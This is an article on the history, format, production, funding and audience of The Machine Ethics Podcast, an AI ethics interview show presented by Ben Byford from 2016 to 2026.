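# The Machine Ethics Podcast: its history, format and production

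## Starting the podcast and keeping it going, 2016 to 2026

The Machine Ethics Podcast is an interview show about the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Ben Byford, a designer, developer and AI ethics consultant in Bristol, England, started it and still presents it. In a typical episode, he talks with one guest for forty minutes to an hour. The guest may be an academic, an author, an engineer or someone who runs a business. The first episode came out on 8 March 2016 and the 119th on 1 December 2026.

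The podcast is close to a one-man operation. Byford is the only person named in the credits on its home page, on its About page and in *Machine Ethics Podcast episodes*, the feed from which podcast apps take their listings. The home page also credits his consultancy, Ethical by Design. The About page adds "and collaborators" after his name, and the feed adds "and friends".

### Why Byford started it, and when

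Byford came to machine ethics from web design. He worked mainly as a freelance web designer between 2009 and 2018, according to sour.studio's *"Machine Learning Ethics" ft. Ben Byford* (2025), the notes to another podcast on which he was a guest. Web design was therefore still his main work for about the first two years of the Machine Ethics Podcast. His jobs ranged from large projects with Virgin.com to sites for small businesses, and he often translated jargon between clients and development teams. He also had a startup in about 2013. In *The AI Bubble with Tim El-Sheikh* (2025), he told El-Sheikh, an entrepreneur, that he and his colleagues often sat in the basement café of Google Campus, a London hub for young technology companies, because they had no money.

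Byford has always had to fit the podcast around other jobs. He also teaches code, design and data science, and makes games. *Ben Byford*, a speaker profile for the games conference Develop, describes him as running a development company, Nuclear Candy Games, and serving as a director of Bristol Games Hub. In 2025 sour.studio listed game projects first among his current work, which also included writing and talking about AI ethics.

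In *Welcome to the Machine Ethics podcast* (2021), a three-minute introduction for new listeners that counts as episode 61, Byford said the show grew out of his interest in AI, big data and the impact of automation "back in 2015". He wanted to learn from people who knew much more than he did, then spread some of their ideas and "give back a little bit".

That recollection dates from five years later, in a recording that also asks for donations and sponsors, and founders' stories get tidier with time. But it matches the Machine Ethics Podcast About page, which lists the show's first purpose as extending Byford's growing interest in AI and the ethics around it. It also fits his March 2018 interview with Greg Edwards, two years into the show, which his summary says he did "to get to grips with the basics of machine learning". Machine learning is the technique by which computers pick up patterns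 from data instead of following hand-written rules. A host posing as an authority would be unlikely to advertise that he was still learning the basics. In the 2021 introduction, he recommends that newcomers start with that episode.

The About page also has a more public aim: to promote debate about technology and society, and to encourage people to build technology, especially decision-making algorithms, that serves "human ideals". Byford calls this a hope, and it is impossible to tell from an episode list whether anyone has built anything differently as a result. Wendell Wallach, a bioethicist who has worked on the morals of machines for decades, described the podcast's effect more modestly as a guest in *An ethos for the future with Wendell Wallach* (2024). He told Byford that the two of them might have moved only "one grain of sand", but that Byford had made so many episodes because he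 could see he was meeting a need.

The first episode, *Testing automated cars Nick Reed*, is dated 8 March 2016, and nothing in the Machine Ethics Podcast episode list is older. Apple's directory, which lists the show as *Machine Ethics Podcast episodes*, also has it active from 2016. But according to the biography under many of the episodes, including the first, Byford "began talking on AI ethics" and started the podcast in 2015. In the 2021 introduction, Byford connects 2015 with his interest in the subject, not with a release. He probably had the idea for the podcast that year, and perhaps began work on it, but published nothing until March 2016, which is the better date for counting episodes or anniversaries.

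### A name with a narrower meaning

Machine ethics is a narrower academic field than the podcast's contents suggest. People in AI ethics ask how we should build and use artificial intelligence and how it affects people and society. People in machine ethics ask whether a machine could itself act morally, and how an engineer would build one that did. They call such a machine an artificial moral agent.

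Wallach's example was a system that looks after someone at home or keeps them company. Such a system will face moral problems, and it has to recognise them as moral, weigh what matters and choose. Machine ethics is about getting it to do so. Whether the company that sells the system should keep recordings of the household is a question for AI ethics, and it would arise even if the system had no moral sense.

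Designers can attempt the first task from the top down, by writing moral principles into the system, or from the bottom up, by letting it learn from cases. Wallach told Byford in 2024 that researchers were only just setting up a few experiments that combine the two, and that very little work had been done overall. Many computer scientists prefer to talk about "value alignment", which means making a machine's values match human ones. Wallach thinks this is roughly what they take machine ethics to be, and that those who pursue it seriously soon find themselves doing ethics.

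Byford knew none of this when he named the show. He told Wallach that he "thought machine ethics was a cool name" and only later found out that it was "actually a thing". When he looked into it, it captivated him, so he began to spend more time on it.

The podcast borrowed its name from a tiny community. Wallach estimated that when he started, there were probably a hundred people in the world who cared about these issues, compared with some 10,000 today "who think they are AI ethicists". Both figures are rough, and his wording suggests he doubts that all of the 10,000 qualify. Byford agreed that few people work on machine ethics proper even now. A monthly show that kept strictly to its title would have struggled to find guests.

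The podcast covered more than machine ethics. Only eight of its 119 episodes have a title or summary that names machine ethics as a subject, and the earliest is the fifteenth, from October 2017.

### From driverless cars to technology at large

Three of the eight episodes in 2016, the show's first year, dealt with self-driving vehicles. Nick Reed, the first guest, worked at TRL, a British transport research organisation, where he was technical lead of a government-backed project to study automated vehicles in Greenwich. Byford asked him how the UK was testing such cars. *Law and autonomous cars with Lucy McCormick* (2016), released in July, was an interview with a barrister who was co-writing a legal textbook on the subject. She and Byford discussed recent crashes involving Google and Tesla cars. In September, Matthew Channon discussed insurance: who pays when nobody is driving, whether liability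 should be strict (owed without proof of fault), and whether a central government fund should cover some of the losses.

Driverless cars were a sensible place to begin, because their decisions can kill and because lawyers and insurers had to settle practical questions about them whatever the philosophers concluded. The other five episodes that year covered a wide range of subjects. Calum Chace discussed long-range scenarios for AI, Cosima Gretton discussed health care, Lydia Nicholas talked about adaptive systems and biased data, and Sam Hill talked about whether machines could suffer. In December, Sam Kinsley discussed the optimism of Silicon Valley and looked at AI from the standpoint of geography. Driverless cars come up occasionally in later conversations, but no episode after the sixth has them in its title.

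In the podcast's second year, Byford recorded *Machine Ethics with Susan and Michael Anderson* (2017) with a philosopher and a computer scientist who had done much to establish the field the show is named after. The Andersons had a leading part in a 2005 symposium on machine ethics and published a book called *Machine Ethics* in 2011. They discussed prima facie duties, which are binding unless a weightier duty overrides them. The idea appeals to people who want to program ethics because it lets them treat a moral conflict as a matter of weighing duties. The following August, Derek Leben described another design, based on the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment about choosing rules without knowing one's own place in society. Leben's machine would pick the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

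In August 2020 Byford introduced the forty-fourth episode, *Moral Machines with Rebecca Raper* (2020), with the words "this month we go back to our roots". Raper was then writing a doctorate on autonomous moral AI, and they discussed why anyone would make a moral machine and whether morals should constrain what it does. No summary from 2016 mentions machine ethics, so the "roots" are the podcast's name, or the reading Byford did after choosing it. Still, the phrase shows that by then he thought of machine ethics as a subject the show had left and could return to.

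Raper came back in June 2026 for an episode called *Safe and Moral AI*. The subjects included whether large language models (the systems behind chatbots) are safe at all, how to govern AI, and whether its progress will widen inequality. The conversation still covered some of the old theme, under the heading of "moral assurance", but most of it was about AI ethics more broadly.

According to the About page, the podcast has grown into a place to discuss ideas "not only in AI but in tech ethics generally". Interviews often turn to current affairs, the future of work or the environment, which should make them more useful to the public and to practitioners, though AI and its ethics remain the core. The episode list only partly supports this. Some episodes are outliers, such as one in 2018 on digital rights before Europe's new data protection law and one in 2026 on computing with organoids, small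 clumps of living cells grown in a laboratory. But most of the breadth comes from AI itself appearing in more places, so Byford could cover comedy, sex robots, recruitment, companion chatbots and data centres without leaving his subject. Machine ethics remains as one of several playlists on the website, alongside topics such as legislation.

### The release record

Episodes have come out about once a month, and Byford tends to open his summaries with "this month". The table counts every numbered episode by publication date. The last column gives the longest gap, in days, between an episode from that year and the next one.

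| Year | Episodes | Numbers | Longest wait (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (from 8 March) | 8 | 1–8 | 73 |
| 2017 | 8 | 9–16 | 72 |
| 2018 | 9 | 17–25 | 65 |
| 2019 | 12 | 26–37 | 56 |
| 2020 | 13 | 38–50 | 57 |
| 2021 | 15 | 51–65 | 66 |
| 2022 | 7 | 66–72 | 137 |
| 2023 | 11 | 73–83 | 68 |
| 2024 | 13 | 84–96 | 54 |
| 2025 | 10 | 97–106 | 61 |
| 2026 (to 1 December) | 13 | 107–119 | 55 |

The podcast's first 119 episodes came out over 3,920 days, an average of about 33 days apart. That average is close to the typical gap, since exactly half of the 118 intervals lasted 31 days or less. Episodes averaged 41 days apart over the first 25, which ran to November 2018, and have averaged 31 days apart since then.

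The peak in 2021 is partly an artefact of the numbering, because four of that year's fifteen episodes were short extras: the three-minute introduction and three compilations of old answers. Without them, 2021 had eleven episodes, fewer than the thirteen in 2020, which had no such extras. 2026 has also had thirteen episodes and no extras, so by this count it already ties with 2020 as the busiest year, with most of December still to come.

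Within each year, episodes came out much less regularly than "this month" implies. Eleven gaps between episodes lasted more than sixty days. Byford also twice released two episodes on one day. In August 2018 he released one on Leben's moral algorithm and a long talk about science fiction films, and in September 2023 he released two interviews after a gap of 68 days. Three more pairs came out on successive days, including one on 30 and 31 December 2020 and another in August 2021, when an ordinary interview was followed by the short introduction.

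The third such pair came just before the longest break in the show's history. Byford released an interview on AI audits on 24 February 2022 and one on the ethics of digital worlds the next day, then nothing for 137 days. The show returned on 12 July with *AI ethics strategy with Reid Blackman* (2022), and Byford did not mention the break in the episode summary. Another episode followed in August, before a 90-day gap, the second longest on record. The two gaps took up more than seven months of 2022 and explain why the show released only seven episodes that year. It released eleven in 2023, and no gap since has reached 70 days.

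## Making an episode: guests, questions, hosts and recording

Episodes came out irregularly, but the programme has hardly changed. Of the 115 numbered episodes released by the end of August 2026, 90 are ordinary interviews. In these, Byford follows much the same order and asks the same few questions at the start and the end.

Guests often have a book to talk about. At least eleven summaries in the Machine Ethics Podcast episode list mention a book the guest had written or was writing, from Calum Chace's in 2016 to Olivia Gambelin's in 2024. Byford also seems to find guests at events. In March 2023 he released a panel discussion he had hosted with the Data Science Festival, and by September two of the four panellists, Marie Oldfield and Alice Thwaite, had each had their own episode. Byford said he had been trying for over a year to arrange the February 2019 episode with Cennydd Bowles, who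 wrote *Future Ethics*.

### The course of an interview

*Robot Rights with David Gunkel* (2020), the forty-seventh episode, is a good example. Gunkel teaches media studies at Northern Illinois University and had recently published a book called *Robot Rights*. Byford first speaks alone for just under a minute, introducing Gunkel, listing the subjects they covered, and telling listeners where to find more episodes, how to write in and how to donate. He probably records these openings after the conversation. He certainly did for the 2024 Wallach interview, because he warned listeners in the opening about a fault near the end.

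Byford then asks the guest who they are and what they do. The show notes credit Gunkel with twelve books and more than eighty articles and chapters. Gunkel mentioned none of them, but said he had paid for graduate school by working as a web developer. Byford, a former web designer, had planned to ask about that later but did so immediately.

Just before the five-minute mark, Byford asked what AI is, a question he says he always asks at the beginning. This time he also asked what a robot is. Gunkel talked for more than three minutes. He called AI an ideology as well as a collection of technologies because, he said, people who use the term assume that an engineer could manufacture what humans do when they think. The word "robot" comes from a 1920 play by Karel Čapek, who took it from a Slavic word for work. Gunkel also placed the Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name, in the 1940s. Byford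 did not correct him, and the mistake is still in the transcript. Wallach gave the right year, 1956, in his own interview. Dates and names in these conversations are worth checking.

The book took up most of the next forty minutes. Gunkel complained that both sides in the debate think "robot rights" means human rights for robots, such as the vote. He prefers the scheme of the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who divided rights into claims, powers, privileges and immunities. Under that scheme, a robot could have one narrow immunity and no other rights. This is awkward in law, which inherited only two categories from Rome, persons and property. When a Māori tribe in New Zealand wanted to protect a river, Gunkel said, it had to seek legal recognition of the river as a person.

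Byford asked whether the answer was to have more categories and then, more importantly, whether robots themselves needed rights. People who defend animal rights usually argue from what animals feel, but a river feels nothing. Gunkel groups robots with rivers because the reason to protect both is how their treatment affects people and communities. He therefore rejects the common view that the discussion can wait until machines are conscious. Byford said this made sense and moved on to children who are rude to Alexa. He didn't ask the sceptic's question of whether a protection that exists for people's sake is really a right of the robot's.

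Byford did raise other objections. He cited Joanna Bryson, a guest in 2017, who opposes this way of thinking about machines. Gunkel replied that opponents cling to a humanism that puts people at the centre and makes everything else a resource. Byford also read out a question from the academic Martin Cunneen about relational ethics, the view that people respond to others first and decide only afterwards what kind of thing they are dealing with. Byford asked whether two people might then reach different verdicts on the same robot. Gunkel agreed they might, and thought the disagreement would be a good way to start a conversation.

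After 43 minutes Byford said "I've kind of run out of questions" and invited Gunkel to bring up anything he liked. Gunkel said that AI ethics had been too European and Christian, and would gain from indigenous and Japanese thought. When Byford asked about the future, Gunkel said he expects people's treatment of robots to change much as their treatment of dogs has, even though dogs themselves are the same. His grandfather shot dogs that wouldn't hunt, whereas Gunkel's vet calls him a "pet parent". With five minutes left, Byford asked his last standard question: what excites you, and what scares you, about this technological future?

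*Moral Agents with Jen Semler* (2026), episode 108, follows the same order. Semler, a philosopher at Cornell Tech in New York, introduced herself, said what she thought AI was, and near the end said what excited and scared her. In between, she argued that a machine could be a moral agent without being conscious. She used the example of a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being exactly like a person except that it experiences nothing. It could still notice what matters morally, weigh it and act on it, so Semler counts it as a moral agent. She doesn't think any existing AI system is close to being one.

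A few things had changed since 2020. Byford now gave the recording date, 24 November 2025, which is useful in a fast-moving subject. The episode came out ten weeks later, although its summary begins "This month". The Wallach interview had come out eight days after it was recorded. A sponsor's message of about 45 seconds followed the date, and Byford had moved the appeal for followers and donations to the end. He also asked about hopes and fears ten minutes before the finish. Semler said she feared a slow erosion of human autonomy, and they then spent another seven minutes discussing the power of technology companies and whether anyone needs artificial moral agents.

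Byford does not polish these recordings much. When Semler apologised for rambling halfway through an explanation and told him "you can cut this", Byford left it in. In his closing remarks, Byford said he had asked "wonky questions", perhaps because he was hungover or unwell, and wished he could do the interview again.

### Recurring questions and compilations

Because Byford asks every guest the same questions, he can edit their answers into compilations. He made seven between January 2019 and September 2025: three on what AI is, two on what scares people about it and two on what excites them. They run from 9 to 24 minutes. An earlier compilation, from March 2017, was a half-hour retrospective with clips from all eight interviews of 2016.

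The main benefit of the Machine Ethics Podcast's compilations is that listeners can quickly hear experts disagree. According to the podcast's *Special edition* page, the third compilation on "what is AI?" has thirteen guests. Reid Blackman describes software that learns by example, Marc Steen thinks of AI as tools, Guy Gadney finds the term too broad, and Oldfield argues that AI doesn't truly exist. The compilation lasts 15 minutes, compared with nearly eleven hours for the original interviews. Wallach told Byford in 2024 that he must have asked enough people by then to know there was no great consensus.

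But the reasoning suffers in a compilation. The second compilation on fears fits ten guests into nine minutes, so each has less than a minute to name a worry and hardly any time to defend it. Gunkel is in the first compilation on what excites people. In the full interview, his answer began with "a lot of what we've talked about today", which means little to someone who hasn't heard the preceding fifty minutes.

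The compilations also mix answers from different years. One from June 2021 includes Lydia Nicholas, whose only interview came out in June 2016, and Damien Williams, who was on the show in March 2021. What people meant by AI changed a good deal in those five years, so a listener who wants to know why two guests disagree may have to look up when each one spoke.

### Interviews, specials and DeepDives

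The table sorts those 115 episodes by kind. The lengths cover episodes up to June 2026.

| Kind | Number | Episodes | Length (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interview | 90 | all the rest | 35–74 |
| Compilation or retrospective | 8 | 10, 26, 56, 59, 62, 86, 91, 103 | 9–31 |
| Event special | 6 | 12, 24, 33, 74, 89, 101 | 13–70 |
| Review of the year | 6 | 49, 66, 73, 84, 96, 107 | 42–78 |
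| DeepDive | 2 | 65, 100 | 31–35 |
| Exchange with another podcaster | 2 | 16, 92 | 64–82 |
| Introduction | 1 | 61 | 3 |

Interviews on the Machine Ethics Podcast were only slightly longer in 2025 than in 2019. The median length listed in the podcast's feed rose from about 48 minutes (ten interviews) to about 51 (seven), and the shortest interview was just under 44 minutes in both years. Two interviews with the same guest can differ by more than the medians did. Rebecca Raper's first, in 2020, lasted 53 minutes, and her second, *Safe and Moral AI with Rebecca Raper* (2026), lasted under 45.

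Byford recorded the first event special at CogX, a London technology conference, in June 2017, at the organisers' invitation. The 65-minute episode, which he called a special report, combines parts of talks, vox pops (brief comments from attendees) and his own thoughts on the event. He made similar episodes at ORGcon, a digital rights conference, in 2019 and at an AI ethics conference in Bristol in 2024, though the Bristol one is only 13 minutes long. In 2018 he interviewed people at a retreat in Norway, where 21 participants spent four days attending workshops, hiking and arguing about AI. The other two specials are recordings of panel discussions, which are closer to ordinary episodes because the speakers have time to answer one another.

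For a DeepDive, Byford interviews several experts on one subject and edits the interviews into one episode. The first, in December 2021, was about AI in games and featured Amandine Flachs, whose company builds game AI; Tommy Thompson, who runs a YouTube channel on the subject; and Richard Bartle, who co-wrote the first virtual world in 1978. They discussed how games use AI, how researchers use games to test it, and which jobs it might replace. The second was the hundredth episode, in May 2025. Four experts discussed AI and the environment, including the water and electricity that data centres use, AI that helps companies find fossil fuels, and practical steps such as choosing a web host that runs on renewable energy.

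Both DeepDives feature three or four experts but are shorter than almost any ordinary interview, which leaves each speaker less than twelve minutes in the first and less than eight in the second. When Bartle came back alone in February 2022, he talked for an hour. The format suits a listener who wants an overview, but it must take far more work per minute than a conversation Byford can publish nearly whole, which may be why he has made only two.

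### Who asks the questions

Byford is the only regular host, and his name is on 110 of the first 111 episodes in the feed. The exception is episode 40, from March 2020, in which Ben Gilburt interviewed Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher. The summary says "we're talking to Rohin Shah" and doesn't mention the different interviewer. The word "we" doesn't reliably show who took part, because Byford uses it in most of his summaries from 2020 onwards, including the one for his conversation with Semler.

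A few people have helped at events. Josie Swords shares the credit for the CogX special, and Herbie Robson shares it for the 2024 Bristol special. Byford was partly a guest himself in the two exchanges with other podcasters.

The annual reviews are the episodes that come closest to having a co-host. Byford's partner was Gilburt for 2020, Merve Hickok for 2021, Gambelin for 2022, Karin Rudolph for both 2023 and 2024, and Lisa Talia Moretti for 2025. The two discuss the year's news in a more two-way conversation than an interview. Rudolph, who runs an AI ethics consultancy in Bristol, also organised the conferences behind two of the event specials.

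Even so, Byford still leads the show. In *2024 in review with Karin Rudolph and Ben Byford* (2024), he opened the episode, asked Rudolph to introduce herself and chose most of the subjects. The website AIhub carried the latest review under a title that names both Moretti and Byford, but AIhub's *The Machine Ethics podcast* (2026) still describes the show as "Hosted by Ben Byford".

### Video calls, studios and lost sound

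Byford records some interviews over the internet and others in person. Remote recording lets him talk to people he could never afford to visit, but the connection can fail, as it did near the end of the Wallach interview, while they were discussing consciousness. Byford had to make a lot of edits and lost part of what Wallach said. He hoped to have Wallach back on the podcast, but had not done so by August 2026.

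Byford's in-person interviews depend on who is nearby. He met Charles Radclyffe at Bristol's Engine Shed for an episode in January 2018, and Kate Devlin in the same city for one in 2019. He visited Semler during a week in the United States. He recorded *2025 wrap up with Lisa Talia Moretti & Ben Byford* (2026) on 9 January and published it four days later, with an apology for being late.

Recording in person hasn't guaranteed good sound. Byford and Rudolph recorded their review of 2023 in the same room, and a year later Byford apologised for the "terrible" audio. They recorded the 2024 review, episode 96, in a studio with cameras, and Byford hoped the sound would be "crystal clear". But in the note he published with the episode, he said there had been audio and video problems and that he should have spent "more time and/or money on it".

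At the start of that recording, he also called it the show's first video podcast, then corrected himself to say it was the first in a studio. The episode list marks two earlier episodes as filmed, the review of 2023 and a conversation with the podcaster Alex Tsakiris from September 2024. Despite the faults, he had filmed four more episodes by August 2026, for a total of seven. The first of the four was a live panel in Bristol, and they did not include the review of 2025.

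## Publishing, funding and finding an audience

Byford publishes each episode on its own page at machine-ethics.net and hosts the audio file on the same site. Podcast apps fetch the audio, so their users never need to visit the page, but it includes a good deal that the apps leave out.

### What is on an episode page

The page for the Wallach interview is one of the more detailed ones. It opens with a summary, written as one long list of topics, and then gives the publication date, the speakers' names, the length (1:03:57) and a count of plays and downloads on the website, which had reached 318 by June 2026. The episode has five tags, including "Capitalism" and "Meditation", and belongs to two playlists, "Philosophy" and "Machine Ethics". The page then has three paragraphs about Wallach's career, followed by the transcript. In recent years most guests have also had an illustrated portrait,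 which podcast apps show as the episode's cover.

The page for *Robotics and autonomy with Alan Winfield* (2017) has much less detail. It has a one-line biography of Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, and no transcript. It links to his blog, his short introduction to robotics and what Byford calls the "EPSC" principles of robotics. He means the EPSRC, a British research funder, and one of the episode's nine tags has the same mistake. Byford also leaves the first "s" out of "consciousness" in the tags for Wallach and Semler. A search for the correct spelling won't match the misspelled tags.

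### Which episodes have transcripts

In August 2026, 50 of the 115 episodes listed for the Machine Ethics Podcast had transcripts. Only 16 of the first 72 episodes had one. From February 2023 to March 2025, Byford provided transcripts for 25 of 26 episodes, all except the conversation with Alex Tsakiris. He has since provided them for nine of 17.

Without a transcript, nobody can search an interview for a name or skim it to decide whether to spend fifty minutes listening. Anyone who wants to quote a guest has to type out the words, and a deaf reader gets only the summary. The gaps also inconvenience people who come for machine ethics itself, because only one of the five oldest episodes in the Machine Ethics playlist, the interview with Wallach, has a transcript. The other four include the interviews with the Andersons and Leben.

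The transcript of Byford's conversation with Wallach contains many errors, because Byford made it with Deepgram, a speech-to-text service, and didn't fully correct it. Garry Kasparov, the chess champion, appears as "Gary Casper off", and "bailiwick" appears as "ballet week". The transcript also doesn't name the speakers, and some paragraphs combine Wallach's words with Byford's. Two transcripts from 2020, for *Belief Systems and AI with Dylan Doyle-Burke* and *Jessie Smith co-designing AI*, include speaker names and times, so a reader can quickly check a doubtful passage against the recording. Byford later provided transcripts for far more episodes, but judging by these examples, they became harder to use.

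### The feed and its mistakes

A podcast feed is a text file that software can read. The Machine Ethics Podcast feed opens with details of the whole show, such as its description, categories and a donation link. Each episode then has an entry with its title, number, summary, date, picture, length and unique identifier, plus the web address and size of the audio file.

Podcast apps download the feed from time to time and add any entry with a new identifier to their list of episodes. When someone presses play, the app gets the audio from the address in the entry. Byford can therefore publish an episode once and reach every app that uses the feed. But his entries don't include the guest's biography, the tags, the recommended links or the transcript, so a listener who wants those has to follow the link to the website.

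Apps also reproduce mistakes in the episode metadata. The title and summary of episode 85 correctly name Guy Gadney as the guest, but the author and subtitle fields name Adam Braus, who was on episode 83. Any app that displays the author field will credit Braus with Gadney's interview. Episode 80 is labelled the "Eighth" in its subtitle, and episode 111 is labelled the "One hundred first".

A wrong duration is harder to spot. The feed gives episode 105, El-Sheikh's second interview, a length of 1:00:53. That is exactly the length of his first, episode 63, yet the second audio file is about 12 million bytes larger. If Byford saved both at the same quality, the size gives the true length:

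- Episode 63: 87,761,431 bytes ÷ 3,653 seconds = about 24,025 bytes per second.
- Episode 105: 99,861,975 bytes ÷ 24,025 bytes per second = about 4,157 seconds, or 69 minutes 17 seconds.

The assumption is safe because episodes 104 and 106 average about 24,020 and 24,035 bytes per second. At its listed length, episode 105 would average more than 27,300, so the interview is probably about eight minutes longer than the feed indicates.

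### Donations, sponsors and a consultancy

Byford asks listeners to support the show through Patreon, a website where people make regular payments to creators. He links to it from the podcast's home page, feed and About page, and on the About page he promises "more content" on Patreon. He doesn't say in any of these places how many people donate or how much they pay.

He has also looked for commercial sponsors. In the 2021 introduction, he invited anyone with a product that might interest his audience to get in touch about sponsoring episodes. The Semler interview, from 2026, included a sponsor's message.

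The podcast can also bring in money indirectly, by finding clients for its host. In July 2018, in the summary of an episode about evolution and AI, Byford announced that he had started a consultancy, Ethical by Design, for companies "looking to implement responsible AI". In the 2021 introduction he said it advised organisations on the "subjects that we talk about in the podcast". The About page and the biography of Byford under many episodes direct potential clients to the consultancy.

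Byford has done similar work for a larger firm, the consultancy Methods, which called him "AI Ethics Consultant here at Methods" when it publicised his appearance on another podcast, HumAIn. The Machine Ethics Podcast was useful marketing for Methods as well as for Byford. The firm later recommended it in a short post in February 2021, when the show had 51 episodes.

Byford sells ethics consulting, so he benefits when companies believe that ethics is difficult and that they need outside help with it. Some episodes come close to a sales pitch. In October 2024, he and Lisa Talia Moretti discussed a directory of AI ethics consultants and how to sell ethics to organisations. Two months later, he and Olivia Gambelin discussed why a company should work with an external consultant. They may well have been right, and Byford is open about the connection between the podcast and his business. He had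 also been making the podcast for more than two years before he announced the business. His commercial interest matters most in episodes on company strategy and seems unlikely to affect a conversation about robot rights.

### How guests and listeners arrive

In the 2021 introduction, Byford asked anyone with experience in the field to email him about their ideas, publications or research, and invited people to submit interviews of their own. Some guests come through events, as the Data Science Festival panellists did, and a fair number return. Gambelin had appeared three times by December 2024. El-Sheikh returned after four years and Rebecca Raper after almost six. In July 2026, Byford said he was talking to Demetrios Brinkmann "for the second time", although no earlier title or summary mentions Brinkmann.

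Listeners mostly need to find The Machine Ethics Podcast through other sites. Its home page recommends iTunes, Spotify, YouTube and TuneIn. Byford also uses social media. In 2024 he named Twitter at the start of episodes, but by December 2026 the home page directed people to Bluesky and Instagram.

He gets help from AIhub, the website of the Association for the Understanding of Artificial Intelligence. Its two pages of posts about the podcast have 48 different titles, starting with Josie Young's episode from March 2021. The selection is wide but leaves out some episodes, including the Wallach interview. A typical post has the episode's summary, an audio player, a description of the show and an invitation to get in touch. AIhub also publishes research news and seminar listings, so its posts show episodes to people who already follow AI but may never browse a podcast directory.

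AIhub reposts episodes weeks after Byford publishes them. The Semler episode appeared there 20 days later, and the Data Science Festival panel 39 days later. AIhub also tidies the text. It corrected the misspelled "engineer collboartions" in Byford's summary of the Semler interview, and where he called the festival panel a "DFA talk", it changed the initials to DSF.

Byford also meets potential listeners in person, and took the podcast to the AI Ethics, Risks and Safety Conference in Bristol in 2024 and 2025. In the 2024 special, Rudolph, the organiser, was pleased with the turnout and the number of technical and business people who took part. Byford hopes such people will listen, and some of them might hire him. The podcast also helps to introduce him at other events. The organisers of an evening on the ethics of computer games billed him on Meetup as a game designer, AI ethicist and host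 of the Machine Ethics Podcast.

### Exchanges with other podcasters

Appearing on someone else's podcast is a cheap way to reach people who already listen to podcasts, and Byford has done so in various forms since 2017. His first exchange was a single recording, *AI and the built environment with Josh Artus and Ben Byford* (2017), in which he and Artus, who produced a podcast for the Conscious Cities movement, interviewed each other about technology in cities.

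Byford has exchanged guest appearances with other podcast hosts. David Yakobovitch, the host of HumAIn, appeared on Byford's show in June 2020, in *Reskilling with David Yakobovitch*. Byford appeared on HumAIn in January 2021, in *How to Repair Trust and Enable Ethics by Design for Machine Learning*. Pinar Guvenc's episode of the Machine Ethics Podcast came out on 8 April 2025, and Byford's episode of her show, which sour.studio publishes, came out on 23 May.

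Dylan Doyle-Burke and Jessie Smith, the hosts of Radical AI, launched their podcast in April 2020 and each appeared on Byford's that autumn. Byford asked Smith to promote Radical AI and told his listeners it was "awesome", but there is no sign that he went on their show in return. He called his conversation with Tsakiris a "podcast swap", which suggests that Tsakiris also released the conversation or had Byford on his own show, but only Byford's episode is on record.

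That makes three confirmed exchanges in ten years, or four if Byford's description of the Tsakiris episode is accurate. This is a modest number, given that he has had at least six other podcasters on his show.

### How many people listen

Byford displays a play counter on each episode page, which many podcasters don't do. Some of the counts from the summer of 2026 are given below.

| Episode and guest | Released | Website plays and downloads | Date of reading |
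|---|---|---|---|
| 13, Alan Winfield | July 2017 | 4,536 | July 2026 |
| 16, Josh Artus | November 2017 | 5,211 | July 2026 |
| 18, Greg Edwards | March 2018 | 952 | July 2026 |
| 90, Wendell Wallach | July 2024 | 318 | June 2026 |
| 93, Lisa Talia Moretti | October 2024 | 411 | July 2026 |
| 102, Adir Ben-Yehuda | July 2025 | 364 | August 2026 |
| 108, Jen Semler | February 2026 | 277 | August 2026 |

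Newer episodes' lower play counts are weak evidence that the podcast has lost most of its audience since 2017. Older episodes have had years longer to collect plays, and the counter covers only the website. If listeners have moved to apps, the figures would fall even if the audience grew.

Age doesn't fully explain the differences, though. *AI 101 with Greg Edwards* (2018) came out only four months after the Artus episode, and Byford recommends it to newcomers, yet it has less than a fifth as many plays. The two 2017 episodes may really have been popular, or automated downloads may have inflated their totals. Figures for recent episodes are more consistent. Semler's interview had 277 plays after about six months, compared with 364 for *Autonomy AI with Adir Ben-Yehuda* (2025) after a year and 411 for *Socio-technical systems with Lisa Talia Moretti* (2024) after 21 months. A new episode probably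 gets most of its website plays early and ends up with a few hundred.

In March 2026, the show had 335 subscribers and 1,942 plays on Castbox, an average of about 18 plays for each of the 109 episodes then available. Castbox is only one of the apps that carry the podcast, and these figures can't be used to estimate total plays or subscribers sensibly without data from Apple or Spotify.

Ratings are even weaker evidence. Pod Engine, a podcast directory, gave the show five out of five in June 2026, based on ten reviews, but people who review a small podcast tend to like it. Pod Engine also gets facts wrong. Its summary of Raper's second interview names the host as "Dr. John Smith", and it says the podcast updates daily, when episodes come out roughly monthly.

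The *Machine Ethics Podcast* has two written reviews on its Apple page. One just praises the interviews. The other is from an American listener who had been considering a PhD related to machine ethics for about a year, but had felt overwhelmed by the research and unsure where to start. They found the podcast "enlightening", and a relief on days when they wanted to dig into an issue but couldn't face a computer screen. They also recommended it to people outside the field. Chartable, a podcast statistics site, dates the review 10/09/20, which could mean 10 September or 9 October 2020.
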